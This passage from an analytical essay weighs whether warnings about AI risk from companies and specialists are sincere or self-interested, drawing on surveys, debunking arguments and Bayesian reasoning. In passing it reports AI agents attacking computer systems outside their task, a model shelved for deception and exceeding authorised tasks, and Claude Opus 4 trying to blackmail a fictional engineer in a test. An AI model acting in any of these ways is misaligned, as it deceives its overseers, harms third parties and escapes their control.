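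The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes a related complaint in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), where he argues that Coxon had belonged to a network of worried effective altruists before he joined either company. If so, Coxon's alarm is weaker evidence about what he saw at the companies, because he may have arrived with it. But he is also less likely to have been trying to sell anything. Goertzel thought the fear seemed heartfelt, and the press reported that Coxon had left two months before his shares vested.

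Dave Karpf, who studies political communication and doubts that superintelligence is near, also rejected the marketing theory. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) says that the insiders believe what they say, but that this is no reason for anyone else to believe it.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and he wanted democratic countries to coordinate limits on the pace of progress and seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

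According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night, including Musk, who had been talking about a psy op earlier in the week. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, had already come out against slowing down.

The backlash then spread to the government. President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs his council of science advisers, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

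#### Who promoted the backlash?

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) investigated that question for the publication Model Republic. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets. He then picked out dozens of accounts that attacked AI safety advocates and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" and linking AI safety to the "woke left". Each line of attack became much more common just after Coxon resigned.

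Johnston traces much of the activity to people connected with the White House, the investment firm a16z and industry-backed political groups such as Leading the Future, the super PAC network that spent heavily on the 2026 elections. He concludes that the critics' accusation of a coordinated, self-interested campaign applies to them as much as to the people they accuse. But he found many posts from commentators with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismiss the fears as hype.

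Johnston also takes a side, as the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for stricter safety practices at AI companies. He searched only for attacks on safety advocates, so he couldn't compare the critics with their opponents. A similar search for posts praising Coxon would probably have found many people whose employers share a few funders. Any news story that reaches 100 million people would likely cause a sudden rise in posts, whether or not anyone coordinated the response.

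His evidence does support the narrower conclusion that people with a financial stake in light regulation did a lot to spread the idea that warnings about AI are financially motivated. That is a reason to check the idea carefully, but it could still be true.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist and popular blogger in the rationalist community who co-wrote *AI 2027*. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he calls the advertising, distraction and capture stories all clearly false. He argues that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb", that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned, and that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies.

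#### Are unaffiliated experts as concerned?

Alexander's main evidence is AI Impacts' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of whom he describes as academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and people who left AI companies to warn about them, such as Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 and later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at about 50%.

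This is strong evidence that the concern doesn't depend on having AI to sell. "Just as concerned" slightly overstates the survey's findings, because the survey didn't compare company staff with similar people elsewhere. AI Impacts' 2023 survey came closer to that comparison. Its medians for industry and academia were equal, which is evidence that working in industry doesn't make researchers much more worried.

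The former employees are weaker evidence against the charge that people warn about AI to gain jobs and standing. Christiano founded a non-profit that researches AI alignment, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded one that warns about AI, so both still work on AI risk. But Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, which suggests that he wasn't motivated by money.

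Alexander also mentions that Yann LeCun, who is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. But LeCun was dismissing these fears long before he founded it, so it can't be the original reason for his opinion. If Amodei's early statements show that he didn't invent his views for profit, LeCun's should count in his favor too, although LeCun was working for Meta for much of that time.

#### Did the leaders believe it first?

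Amodei debated strategy on superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he hoped AI organisations could cooperate on safety as their number grew. That year he also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI build a coalition of AI companies to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

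The idea of a coordinated slowdown predates Anthropic's share listing, so Amodei didn't invent it for that purpose. Sam Altman's 2015 warning also came before OpenAI had anything to sell.

But people who sincerely believe AI is dangerous can still benefit from saying so, and may say it more when they benefit most. Amodei's early statements do little to explain why the companies' warnings became so much louder in September 2026, when both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. The timing also has an innocent explanation, since AI agents had just attacked real computer systems and a colleague had just resigned in front of 100 million people.

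#### Would the plots be bad for business?

Some of the evidence supports Alexander. A company can show that its AI is powerful by solving hard problems, without suggesting that it might kill people. Warnings also help people who want to shut the industry down. When Senator Bernie Sanders announced that he would propose a ban on superintelligence, he quoted people from the AI companies admitting that the technology could threaten humanity. In September 2026 the president was calling the risk a hoax, so it was a bad time for a company to ask to write its own regulations.

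But years of warnings haven't ruined Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that customers and the media sometimes respond similarly. Competitors then copy the practice to keep up, which he calls a "race to the top". The strategy is respectable, but it works only if a reputation for safety is good for business.

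A slowdown could also protect whoever is ahead, because the leader could keep its position with less effort if every competitor slowed down too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believed that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed a slowdown. Amodei himself wrote that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice commercial advantage. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may well be genuine, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

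Whether a plot would be foolish is a weak test anyway, because companies often do foolish things. Alexander's other two arguments are better, although they don't answer every charge:

| Charge | Outside experts share the concern | Leaders were worried before they had companies | The plots would be bad business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | The concern didn't begin as advertising | The leaders are probably sincere, but could still choose when to speak | Doubtful, since a reputation for safety attracts staff and customers |
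| Distraction | No answer, because sincere warnings can distract people too | No answer, for the same reason | Little answer, because changing the subject is cheap |
| Regulatory capture | Many outsiders want action, though not necessarily the companies' version | Amodei wanted coordination before he had a lead to protect | Depends on what the rules say |
| Jobs, grants and standing | Little answer, because some outsiders live on grants for this work | No answer, because specialists aren't company leaders | No answer |

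Alexander's arguments do least to answer the charge of distraction, but there is other evidence. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments couldn't show whether concern about existential risk leaves legislators or newspapers with less time for those harms, which is closer to Shoker's complaint. But Amodei's September essay drew attention to his industry's recent failures, which he gave as one of his two main reasons for slowing down.

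Alexander is not neutral about the companies. In *Against SURA* (2026), he argues that without a global pause, the next best hope is for companies that take alignment seriously to be as far ahead as possible, so they can use their lead to do safety research. This view gives him a reason to want the public to trust Anthropic. Most of his evidence is public, though, so readers can check it.

### What did the companies give up?

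An action is evidence of sincerity only if a sincere company is more likely to take it than a cynical one. Suppose 90% of sincere companies and 80% of cynical ones would publish an essay calling for a slowdown. Reading the essay should hardly change your mind about the company, because sincere companies are only about 1.1 times as likely to publish it. Holding back a finished product would be much stronger evidence if 40% of sincere companies and 5% of cynical ones would do it, since sincere companies would then be eight times as likely to.

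In autumn 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks. The decision presumably cost OpenAI sales, though it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Businesses don't want to buy an agent that lies to them or exceeds its instructions, so a purely commercial company might have shelved the model too. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence about how seriously its leaders take the risk of human extinction.

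#### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), he said no particular incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

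Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated how much difference this would make. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives their results. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence:

| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
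|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in training one model | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months (for a wait of 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The effects are small because research continues in the meantime. A company that can't yet use its newest AI model still has the previous one, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates aren't independent, since they rely on the same model. Lifland thinks it slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay, but even the longer wait would give far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

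The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), who is very worried about AI, is scathing about Amodei's plan in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared the plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After seeing the 14-day promise, he changed the lower speed to 85 km/h.

The six-week delay may have set Anthropic back considerably, even if competitors' progress meant that it made the world hardly any safer. Amodei points out that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could be a large part of a lead. Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff towards safety and security work, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. To judge its sincerity, you would want to know how much the company gave up by doing all this, which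 outsiders can't easily calculate.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, after falling below their $83 listing price the week before. Perhaps investors like caution, or perhaps they had feared something worse. We can't tell which from one morning's price, but the rise makes the delay look less like a sacrifice.

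#### A weak bill and a large share sale

In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have allowed the federal government to block a model only if it showed a court that there was an imminent risk of catastrophe, and would have overridden some state laws. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who is worried about AI, followed the dispute in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He thought the draft was stronger than a rival bill in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill.

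Anthropic's draft fits a form of regulatory capture in which a company asks for a lenient national law to replace stricter local ones. The usual theory of capture predicts instead that a rich company will ask for strict rules, because it can afford to comply and its competitors can't. A company that wants lenient rules has no reason to exaggerate the danger. The draft is therefore evidence that Anthropic acts in its own interest, but it counts against the theory that the company frightens people to get strict regulation.

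Anthropic admitted that the wording on state laws needed work. In his November essay, Amodei proposed mandatory testing by the government or by evaluators it licenses, and wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. He may have changed his mind or been responding to the criticism.

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, gave other reasons to doubt Anthropic, including its deals for $500 billion of computing power and its dropping of a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that he said had cost the company a lot, such as supporting a Californian safety law, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies and filtering biological questions so strictly that it put off customers. Mowshowitz agrees that these were expensive. Amodei conceded that a cynic could find an ulterior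 motive for each decision. But that would take several different motives, and a single belief that AI is dangerous explains most of the list more simply.

Anthropic went ahead with its share listing on 19 November and raised $81 billion, a record. Karpf had complained in September that Amodei was very concerned about AI, yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". The listing is a fair test of whether Amodei thinks Anthropic should race, but not of whether he thinks AI is dangerous. He has argued for years that a careful company needs to be among the leaders, and staying there takes a lot of money. He would therefore have had reason to sell the shares whether he believed that argument or only wanted to be rich.

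### Who pays the specialists?

Risk specialists outside the companies mostly depend on donors, few of which are large. The biggest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gives away money Dustin Moskovitz made as a co-founder of Facebook. Another is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which, as Ough notes, gets some of its money from Jaan Tallinn, who helped found Skype.

The sums are small compared with the industry's. Anthropic's share sale raised about 400 times as much as Coefficient Giving has given since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. But a person's judgement depends on their own income, so someone whose whole salary comes from one grant has a serious conflict of interest even if the grant is small by the industry's standards.

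Having few funders makes this worse. A researcher with two possible donors, rather than ten, may avoid any conclusion that either would dislike. This may not push estimates of the risk upwards, though. A specialist who decided that AI was harmless would probably lose the reason for their grant, but donors might also be unenthusiastic about one who decided that everybody was doomed. Some people in the field complain that several of its founders, including very pessimistic ones, could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy. So the pressure may be towards whatever views its staff consider reasonable, which include taking the risk seriously.

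Money also doesn't explain well why skilled people choose this work, since many technical specialists could earn far more by making AI more capable. Money may better explain why people stay after ten years, when their skills, friends and reputation are all in one field. Attention can matter as much as money at that stage, and a specialist who says everything will probably be fine is unlikely to reach a mass audience.

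#### Shares in AI companies

Thayer also pointed out that Moskovitz and Tallinn, who fund a lot of work on AI risk, are both investors in Anthropic. Both say they invested to help steer a more responsible company. Many specialists who work for AI developers own shares too.

These shares give their owners a reason to think that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors and that regulation should fall hardest on those competitors. They don't give anyone an obvious reason to exaggerate the risk of extinction, since strict regulation would probably make the shares worth less. A specialist with Anthropic shares could therefore estimate the danger without bias and still be badly biased about who should be allowed to build AI.

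People without shares may also be affected. According to Fortune's report on Anthropic's filing, the company's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If much of that money goes to AI safety, the field's future budget will depend on Anthropic's share price, and some specialists may hesitate to criticise a company whose success could pay their salaries. So far they have been fairly willing to do so. Lifland, Häggström and Mowshowitz all criticised Anthropic publicly in the weeks around its listing.

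#### Dan Hendrycks and SB 1047

The best-known accusation against an individual specialist concerned SB 1047, the Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, and had co-founded Gray Swan, a start-up that sells tools for testing the safety of AI models. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors every year from 2026. In the summer of 2024, critics pointed out that Hendrycks was promoting a law that could create customers for his company.

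This was a clear conflict of interest in Thompson's sense, whatever Hendrycks's motives were. He responded by announcing he would give up his shares in Gray Swan and advise it without pay, and he challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same with their investments. He continued to support SB 1047 until the veto that September. Ng's Halloween letter, published a month later, still linked to the affair and described it as a "concerning conflict of interest", without naming Hendrycks or mentioning that he had given up the shares.

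In 2023, before Gray Swan launched, Hendrycks's centre organised a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so he was worried before he had the shares. He also kept supporting the bill after giving them up, which suggests they weren't his main reason for supporting it. This isn't conclusive, because abandoning the bill would have been humiliating, and he still had colleagues at Gray Swan who stood to gain. His post at the Center for AI Safety also still depended on people taking AI risk seriously.

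## Does explaining where a belief came from discredit it?

Concluding that a belief is false just because it has a disreputable origin is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Suppose Dan Hendrycks had supported SB 1047 only because it would bring customers to his start-up. That would be a good reason to distrust him, but it wouldn't change how dangerous AI is. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. He was right about the structure, even though daydreams are a poor source of chemistry.

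A careful critic of risk specialists can avoid this mistake by making a debunking argument instead. This is an argument that people aren't justified in holding a belief, which could be so even if the belief is true.

### One argument, two targets

Here is a debunking argument against the worried:

1. Risk specialists believe that the danger from AI is large because of their friends, careers and incomes.
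2. Their friends, careers and incomes would have led them to this belief whether or not it was true.
3. If something leads people to a belief, and would have done so whether or not the belief was true, then their holding it is no evidence for it, and they aren't justified in holding it unless they have some other reason.
4. So the fact that risk specialists believe that the danger from AI is large is no evidence that it is, and they aren't justified in believing it unless they have some other reason.

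Here is the same argument against the unworried, with only the group and the size of the danger changed:

1. AI developers believe that the danger from AI is small because of their friends, careers and incomes.
2. Their friends, careers and incomes would have led them to this belief whether or not it was true.
3. If something leads people to a belief, and would have done so whether or not the belief was true, then their holding it is no evidence for it, and they aren't justified in holding it unless they have some other reason.
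4. So the fact that AI developers believe that the danger from AI is small is no evidence that it is, and they aren't justified in believing it unless they have some other reason.

(Many people at AI companies think the danger is large, so the second argument applies only to those who don't.)

Anyone who accepts one of these arguments and rejects the other has to explain why a premise is true of one group and false of the other. Premise 2 is the hardest to defend for either group, because it implies that friends and money completely determine what people believe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger both came to hold beliefs that their positions at the time did not encourage. Yudkowsky set out to build advanced AI quickly and then became afraid of it. Hubinger works for Anthropic and publicly warns that AI could kill everyone.

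A much more plausible claim is that friends, careers and incomes make people somewhat more likely to hold a belief than the evidence alone would. But this claim supports a weaker conclusion, because the belief would still be some evidence, only less than it seemed. Nearly everyone in the debate will also say they have other reasons for their belief, the arguments and experiments that persuaded them, and the debunking argument can't show that those are bad.

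### When should the cause of a belief make you doubt it?

Some causes of a belief are also good reasons for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, starts with the example of believing that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and supports it. Similarly, telling people that they only worry about AI because an AI agent broke into a government portal doesn't discredit their worry, since the break-in is a good reason for it.

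A belief's cause is more troubling when it has nothing to do with whether the belief is true. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation mostly accepted the distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is. Harvard students mostly rejected it, although they had heard the same arguments. Cohen found this disturbing because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

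If every irrelevant influence discredited a belief, we would have to give up most of our beliefs about politics, religion and morality. According to Vavova, White argues that cases of irrelevant influence worry us only because they involve something else, such as disagreement with other capable people. He also doubts that people should have to prove their own reliability without using any of the reasoning in question, because that requirement leads to scepticism about almost everything.

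Vavova thinks we can take irrelevant influences seriously without going that far. She imagines that you take part in an experiment. You watch a short video, read some data about pet therapy for elderly patients, and leave convinced that it works. Then the experimenters email to say that half the participants' videos contained hidden cues that made the data seem compelling, and that they can't tell you which half you were in. It would be silly to reply that the data really were compelling, so you must have been in the lucky half. Her rule is roughly this:

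You should revise your confidence in a belief to the extent that you have good reason to think you are mistaken. That reason must not depend on the belief or on your arguments for it.

Some invented numbers show how much to revise. Suppose the hidden cues convinced everyone who saw them, while the data alone convinced half of the other participants. Then two thirds of the convinced people saw the cues, so that is your chance of having seen them. Say you originally gave the therapy a 50% chance of working, and that you should give it 90% if you were convinced without the cues. Your confidence should now be about 63%:

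(1/3 × 90%) + (2/3 × 50%) ≈ 63%

You become less sure, but you don't fall below the 50% you started with.

Vavova's rule requires people to respond to evidence that they are biased, but not to the mere possibility of error. The experimenter might also be the victim of somebody's hidden cues, but has no evidence of it and so needn't worry. Vavova thus avoids general scepticism, because people don't have to prove that they are unbiased before they may believe anything.

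Imagine a researcher who in 2021 had job offers from MIRI and another AI safety organisation, thought them equally good places to learn the truth, and tossed a coin. She joined MIRI and came to share her colleagues' average estimate of 70%, when the average elsewhere was 19%. If she would have said 19% had the coin landed the other way, she is in much the same position as Cohen. She can't restore her confidence by saying that MIRI's arguments are correct, because her judgement of them is in doubt. She could restore some of it with independent evidence that the other organisation's staff were more likely to go wrong, for instance because a charismatic director dominated every discussion there. The same is true of an engineer who tosses a coin and joins a company where everyone finds the danger laughable.

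A researcher who was already worried before she joined, by contrast, didn't get her belief from her colleagues. The self-selection described earlier gives outsiders a reason to give less weight to the field's agreement, but it gives her no new reason to think she reasoned badly.

Most real people are probably somewhere between these two researchers. They know that their surroundings have influenced them, but not by how much. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls similar situations "gray cases", in which learning about a belief's cause is worrying and justifies further inquiry, but doesn't justify giving the belief up. A specialist might spend a month reading the best sceptical writing, and a sceptical engineer might do the same with the best case for concern.

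### Showing that somebody else is biased

Premise 1 of the debunking argument also needs evidence, and people often accept it too easily when it concerns their opponents. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) examines several ways of concluding that someone who disagrees with you is biased.

You can't show that clever, well-informed opponents are biased by assuming that you are right and that only bias could explain their mistake. You could say the same about anyone who disagrees with you, including people who know far more than you do. It is fairer to call people biased when they reject overwhelming evidence, as members of the Flat Earth Society do. Nobody has evidence that strong about whether AI will cause extinction.

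You can also cast doubt on a belief by pointing to something known to distort judgment. If a man at a school music contest thought that Aksel had played better than Kirsten, and you learned that he was Aksel's father, it would be sensible to ignore his opinion, unless he was also a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism. So whatever might counteract a bias matters as well as its cause. Shares in an AI company and a salary for working on AI risk are both plausible causes of bias. Giving up the shares, or publishing your own failed predictions, should count somewhat against the suspicion of bias.

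People also reason that one side must be biased and that they are not, so the other side must be. Ballantyne thinks psychology gives us good reason to distrust this reasoning. People look for their own bias by introspection, which rarely detects it, but judge other people's bias by watching what they do. Most therefore conclude that they are less biased than others. In one experiment, American and Canadian students who disagreed with the US president's decision to invade Iraq thought he was more self-interested than students who agreed with it did. Ballantyne compares our position to that of a pilot at high altitude, who may feel clear-headed while short of oxygen and so needs a gauge. A specialist's or developer's strong impression that only the other group is biased is just as unreliable as the pilot's feeling.

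You can sometimes discount what people say without thinking that any of them is biased. A juror knows that a lawyer looks for expert witnesses who favour her side, so the juror can give their testimony less weight even if every witness is fair. The same discount is warranted when companies publicise sincere sceptics of AI risk and when donors fund people who are sincerely worried about it.

### Trusting a person or checking an argument

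Bias matters most when you have only someone's word for a claim. If an employee of an AI company says that internal safety tests were reassuring but the results are secret, you have to rely on the employee's honesty and judgment. If a mathematician paid by the same company publishes a proof, you can check each step, and then the mathematician's pay is irrelevant. The same is true of an experiment that other people can repeat.

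Someone who can't follow a proof, however, still has to trust the people who checked it, though that is easier if some of them wanted to find a mistake. Bias can also influence which experiments people run and publish, so a set of results can mislead even if every one of them is correct.

Much of the case for existential risk from AI is public but can't be checked like a proof, because how convincing it is depends on judgments about concepts that fit AI imperfectly. For example, when Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the fictional engineer, one expert may see the beginnings of a drive for self-preservation, while another may think the model continued a story in the way such stories usually go. They could agree about every word the model wrote and still disagree about whether it wanted to survive, because we developed words such as "want", "goal" and "deceive" for people and animals.

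Slight differences of judgment can add up to a large difference in the final estimate. Suppose an argument for catastrophe has five steps, all of which must hold, and an unbiased judge would give each step a 70% chance if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 17%. These are the results for people who lean slightly one way or the other:

| Probability given to each step | Probability of catastrophe |
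|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |

The highest estimate is about four times the lowest, yet nobody has made a mistake that a critic could point to. So the arguer's bias still matters, even though the argument is public. Readers can rely less on the arguer by assigning their own probabilities to the steps, but then their leanings will affect the result.

### How far should a biased warning move you?

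Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. A specialist then tells you that it is. You believe that she would say this 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't, so her warning is four times as likely if the danger is real. To find the new odds, you multiply the old ones by this ratio:

1 to 9 × 4 = 4 to 9, or about 31%

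Then you learn about her friends, career and income, and decide there is a 64% chance she would have given the warning whatever the evidence. That means she would warn you about 93% of the time if the danger were real and 71% of the time if it weren't. Her warning is now only 1.3 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, so your estimate should be about 13%.

If you were certain that she would have given the warning whether or not it was true, the ratio would be 1 and your estimate would return to 10%, not zero. In *Experts*, Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. You should stop relying on him, but the blindfold is not evidence against the red car he has just announced.

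The same arithmetic applies to a developer who tells you that AI is safe. Suppose this reassurance is, at face value, four times as likely if there is no serious danger:

| How you treat the report | After a specialist's warning | After a developer's reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Take it at face value (ratio of 4) | 31% | 3% |
| Discount most of it (ratio of 1.3) | 13% | 8% |
| Discount all of it (ratio of 1) | 10% | 10% |

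A specialist's bias removes support for their claim without disproving it. Suppose you put the chance of danger at 10% before hearing a specialist's warning. The warning could only lower that estimate if the specialist were more likely to give it when there was no danger, which would be very strange.

However, the calculation assumes you arrived at 10% without the specialist's help. Many people first heard of the danger from specialists. If your 10% already includes one warning you took at face value, you discount it completely by dividing the odds by four, which gives 1 to 36, or about 3%. Learning about bias can therefore lower your estimate a lot, but only to what it would have been if you had never heard the warning.

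A biased person's failure to make a good case can also be evidence against their position. If a lawyer with plenty of time and money can offer only a weak defence, there may not be a better one. But the evidence is then the weakness of the arguments, which you can only discover by examining them.

### Goldman's and Anderson's tests

Most people can't assess all the technical arguments about AI, so they have to decide whom to believe. Goldman recommends five kinds of evidence for this. One is the experts' arguments, which he thinks can tell a layperson something even if they don't fully understand the debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. He adds that quick, smooth answers are a poor guide, because a skilled debater can produce them without knowing much.

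Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, wanted tests that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web could use. She suggests three questions about a person who makes a scientific claim:

- Are they expert? She ranks people on a ladder that runs from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to the leaders of the field in question.
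- Are they honest? Warning signs include conflicts of interest, misleading statistics and persistent misrepresentation of opponents.
- Are they accountable to other experts? Warning signs include avoiding peer review and repeating a claim after someone has refuted it, without responding to the refutation.

The last sign is easy to check, even for a reader who knows no biology. In her example, someone says that there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist replies with a series of fossils that leads from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the first person repeats the claim without responding to the evidence.

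Anderson also asks whether the trustworthy experts agree. She found that a few web searches were enough to establish that they did on climate change. In one survey of the scientific literature, 75% of papers accepted human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it.

The tests give much less clear results for AI risk:

| Test | Worried experts | Unworried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Standing in AI research | Include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | Include Yann LeCun |
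| Agreement from other experts | The median AI researcher gives extinction or something similar a 5% chance, which is far from negligible | The same researcher thinks it unlikely |
| Interests | Salaries, grants and reputations | Salaries, shares and reputations |
| Answers to opponents | Have ready answers to common objections, but have faced few full-time critics | Some have studied the case for concern closely, but many AI researchers hardly know it |
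| Accountability | Some grade their own failed forecasts in public, but much of their research appears first on their own forums | Some explain their forecasts at length, but companies keep many test results secret |
| Track record | Better at predicting AI progress, though some expected it too soon | Worse at predicting AI progress, but perhaps better at predicting how slowly it would change the economy |

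Neither side clearly wins. Even Anderson's ladder is hard to use, because people disagree about which field's experts it should rank. The most eminent AI researchers disagree with one another, and the top-ranked specialists in AI risk are largely people who were worried enough about it to become experts.

The tests are better for identifying individual lapses, such as Ng's silence about the shares Hendrycks gave up, or Yampolskiy's use of "AI risk denial" for doubts that many AI researchers share. But both camps include careful people who avoid such lapses, and you can't use the tests to decide which of them to believe.

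#### Suspending judgment

Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until the experts reach a consensus, and there is no consensus about extinction from AI. This is reasonable advice about what to believe, but a government that suspends judgment still has to decide what to do. Suspending judgment isn't the same as assuming that there is no danger. Someone who doesn't know whether a mushroom is poisonous doesn't eat it. But a mushroom is easy to go without, while going without advanced AI could mean giving up large benefits if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

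#### Can laypeople use the tests at all?

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that tests like these can't help people who don't already know whom to trust. A well-prepared debater will usually beat a genuine expert who debates poorly. Agreement among experts is easy to measure, but critics can always call it groupthink, and a layperson can't easily tell whether they are right. Scientists have to trust one another because nobody can repeat everyone else's work, and it takes detailed knowledge of a field to say how much trust is too much. Levy thinks that people use the tests to extend their existing trust to new people and claims.

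This describes much of the argument about AI well. A reader who trusts the rationalist community sees a field that rewards criticism and publishes its mistakes, while a reader who distrusts it sees the same prizes and posts as self-congratulation by a closed group. Still, Levy's objection is weaker against tests with simple, public answers, such as whether an author disclosed his shares or what a forecaster predicted in 2022, because readers can check these without trusting either camp.

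Goldman's treatment of agreement is also controversial. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that agreement can have some value even without independence. He has a point. If a careful person spends a year choosing which expert to follow, her choice is some evidence that the expert is good, even if she then repeats everything he says. Her choice would be much weaker evidence if she had just followed the same guru as her friends.

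### Are stories about motive too easy to reverse?

A common objection to explaining beliefs by motives is that such explanations fit everyone equally well and so explain nothing. Specialists might exaggerate the danger to protect their jobs, but developers might also play it down to protect their profits. If only people with high estimates become specialists, then perhaps superforecasters have low estimates because the worried ones have already left to work on AI risk. You can tell the same story about experts on nuclear war or climate change.

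The objection succeeds against claims of bias made without evidence. If all you know is that each side has a motive, you have no reason to think that either side's estimates are further from the truth than the other's. But motives may still affect the estimates, and the two sides' biases may not cancel out, because one may be much stronger.

The best reply is to find a prediction that the reversed story wouldn't make. Kunda's caffeine study did this by comparing women, whom the article threatened, with men, whom it didn't. For AI, you could compare colleagues who own different amounts of stock, or check whether specialists' risk estimates fall when they leave the field and no longer need grants.

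An explanation of a belief can apply to other subjects without being defective. If specialists in a danger generally rate it higher than other people do, the explanation should also fit nuclear specialists, as it did in the 2022 tournament.

Even good evidence that a motive influenced people's conclusions won't always show which side is wrong. Barnes and Bero found that review authors with links to the tobacco industry were far more likely to conclude that passive smoking is harmless. Tobacco companies could have replied that it was the other authors who were biased. We can reject that reply because of the evidence that passive smoking harms people.

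### Do the probabilities have any grounds?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that nobody has good grounds for any particular probability of extinction from AI. If they are right, it hardly matters who is biased, because an unbiased expert's number would be a guess too.

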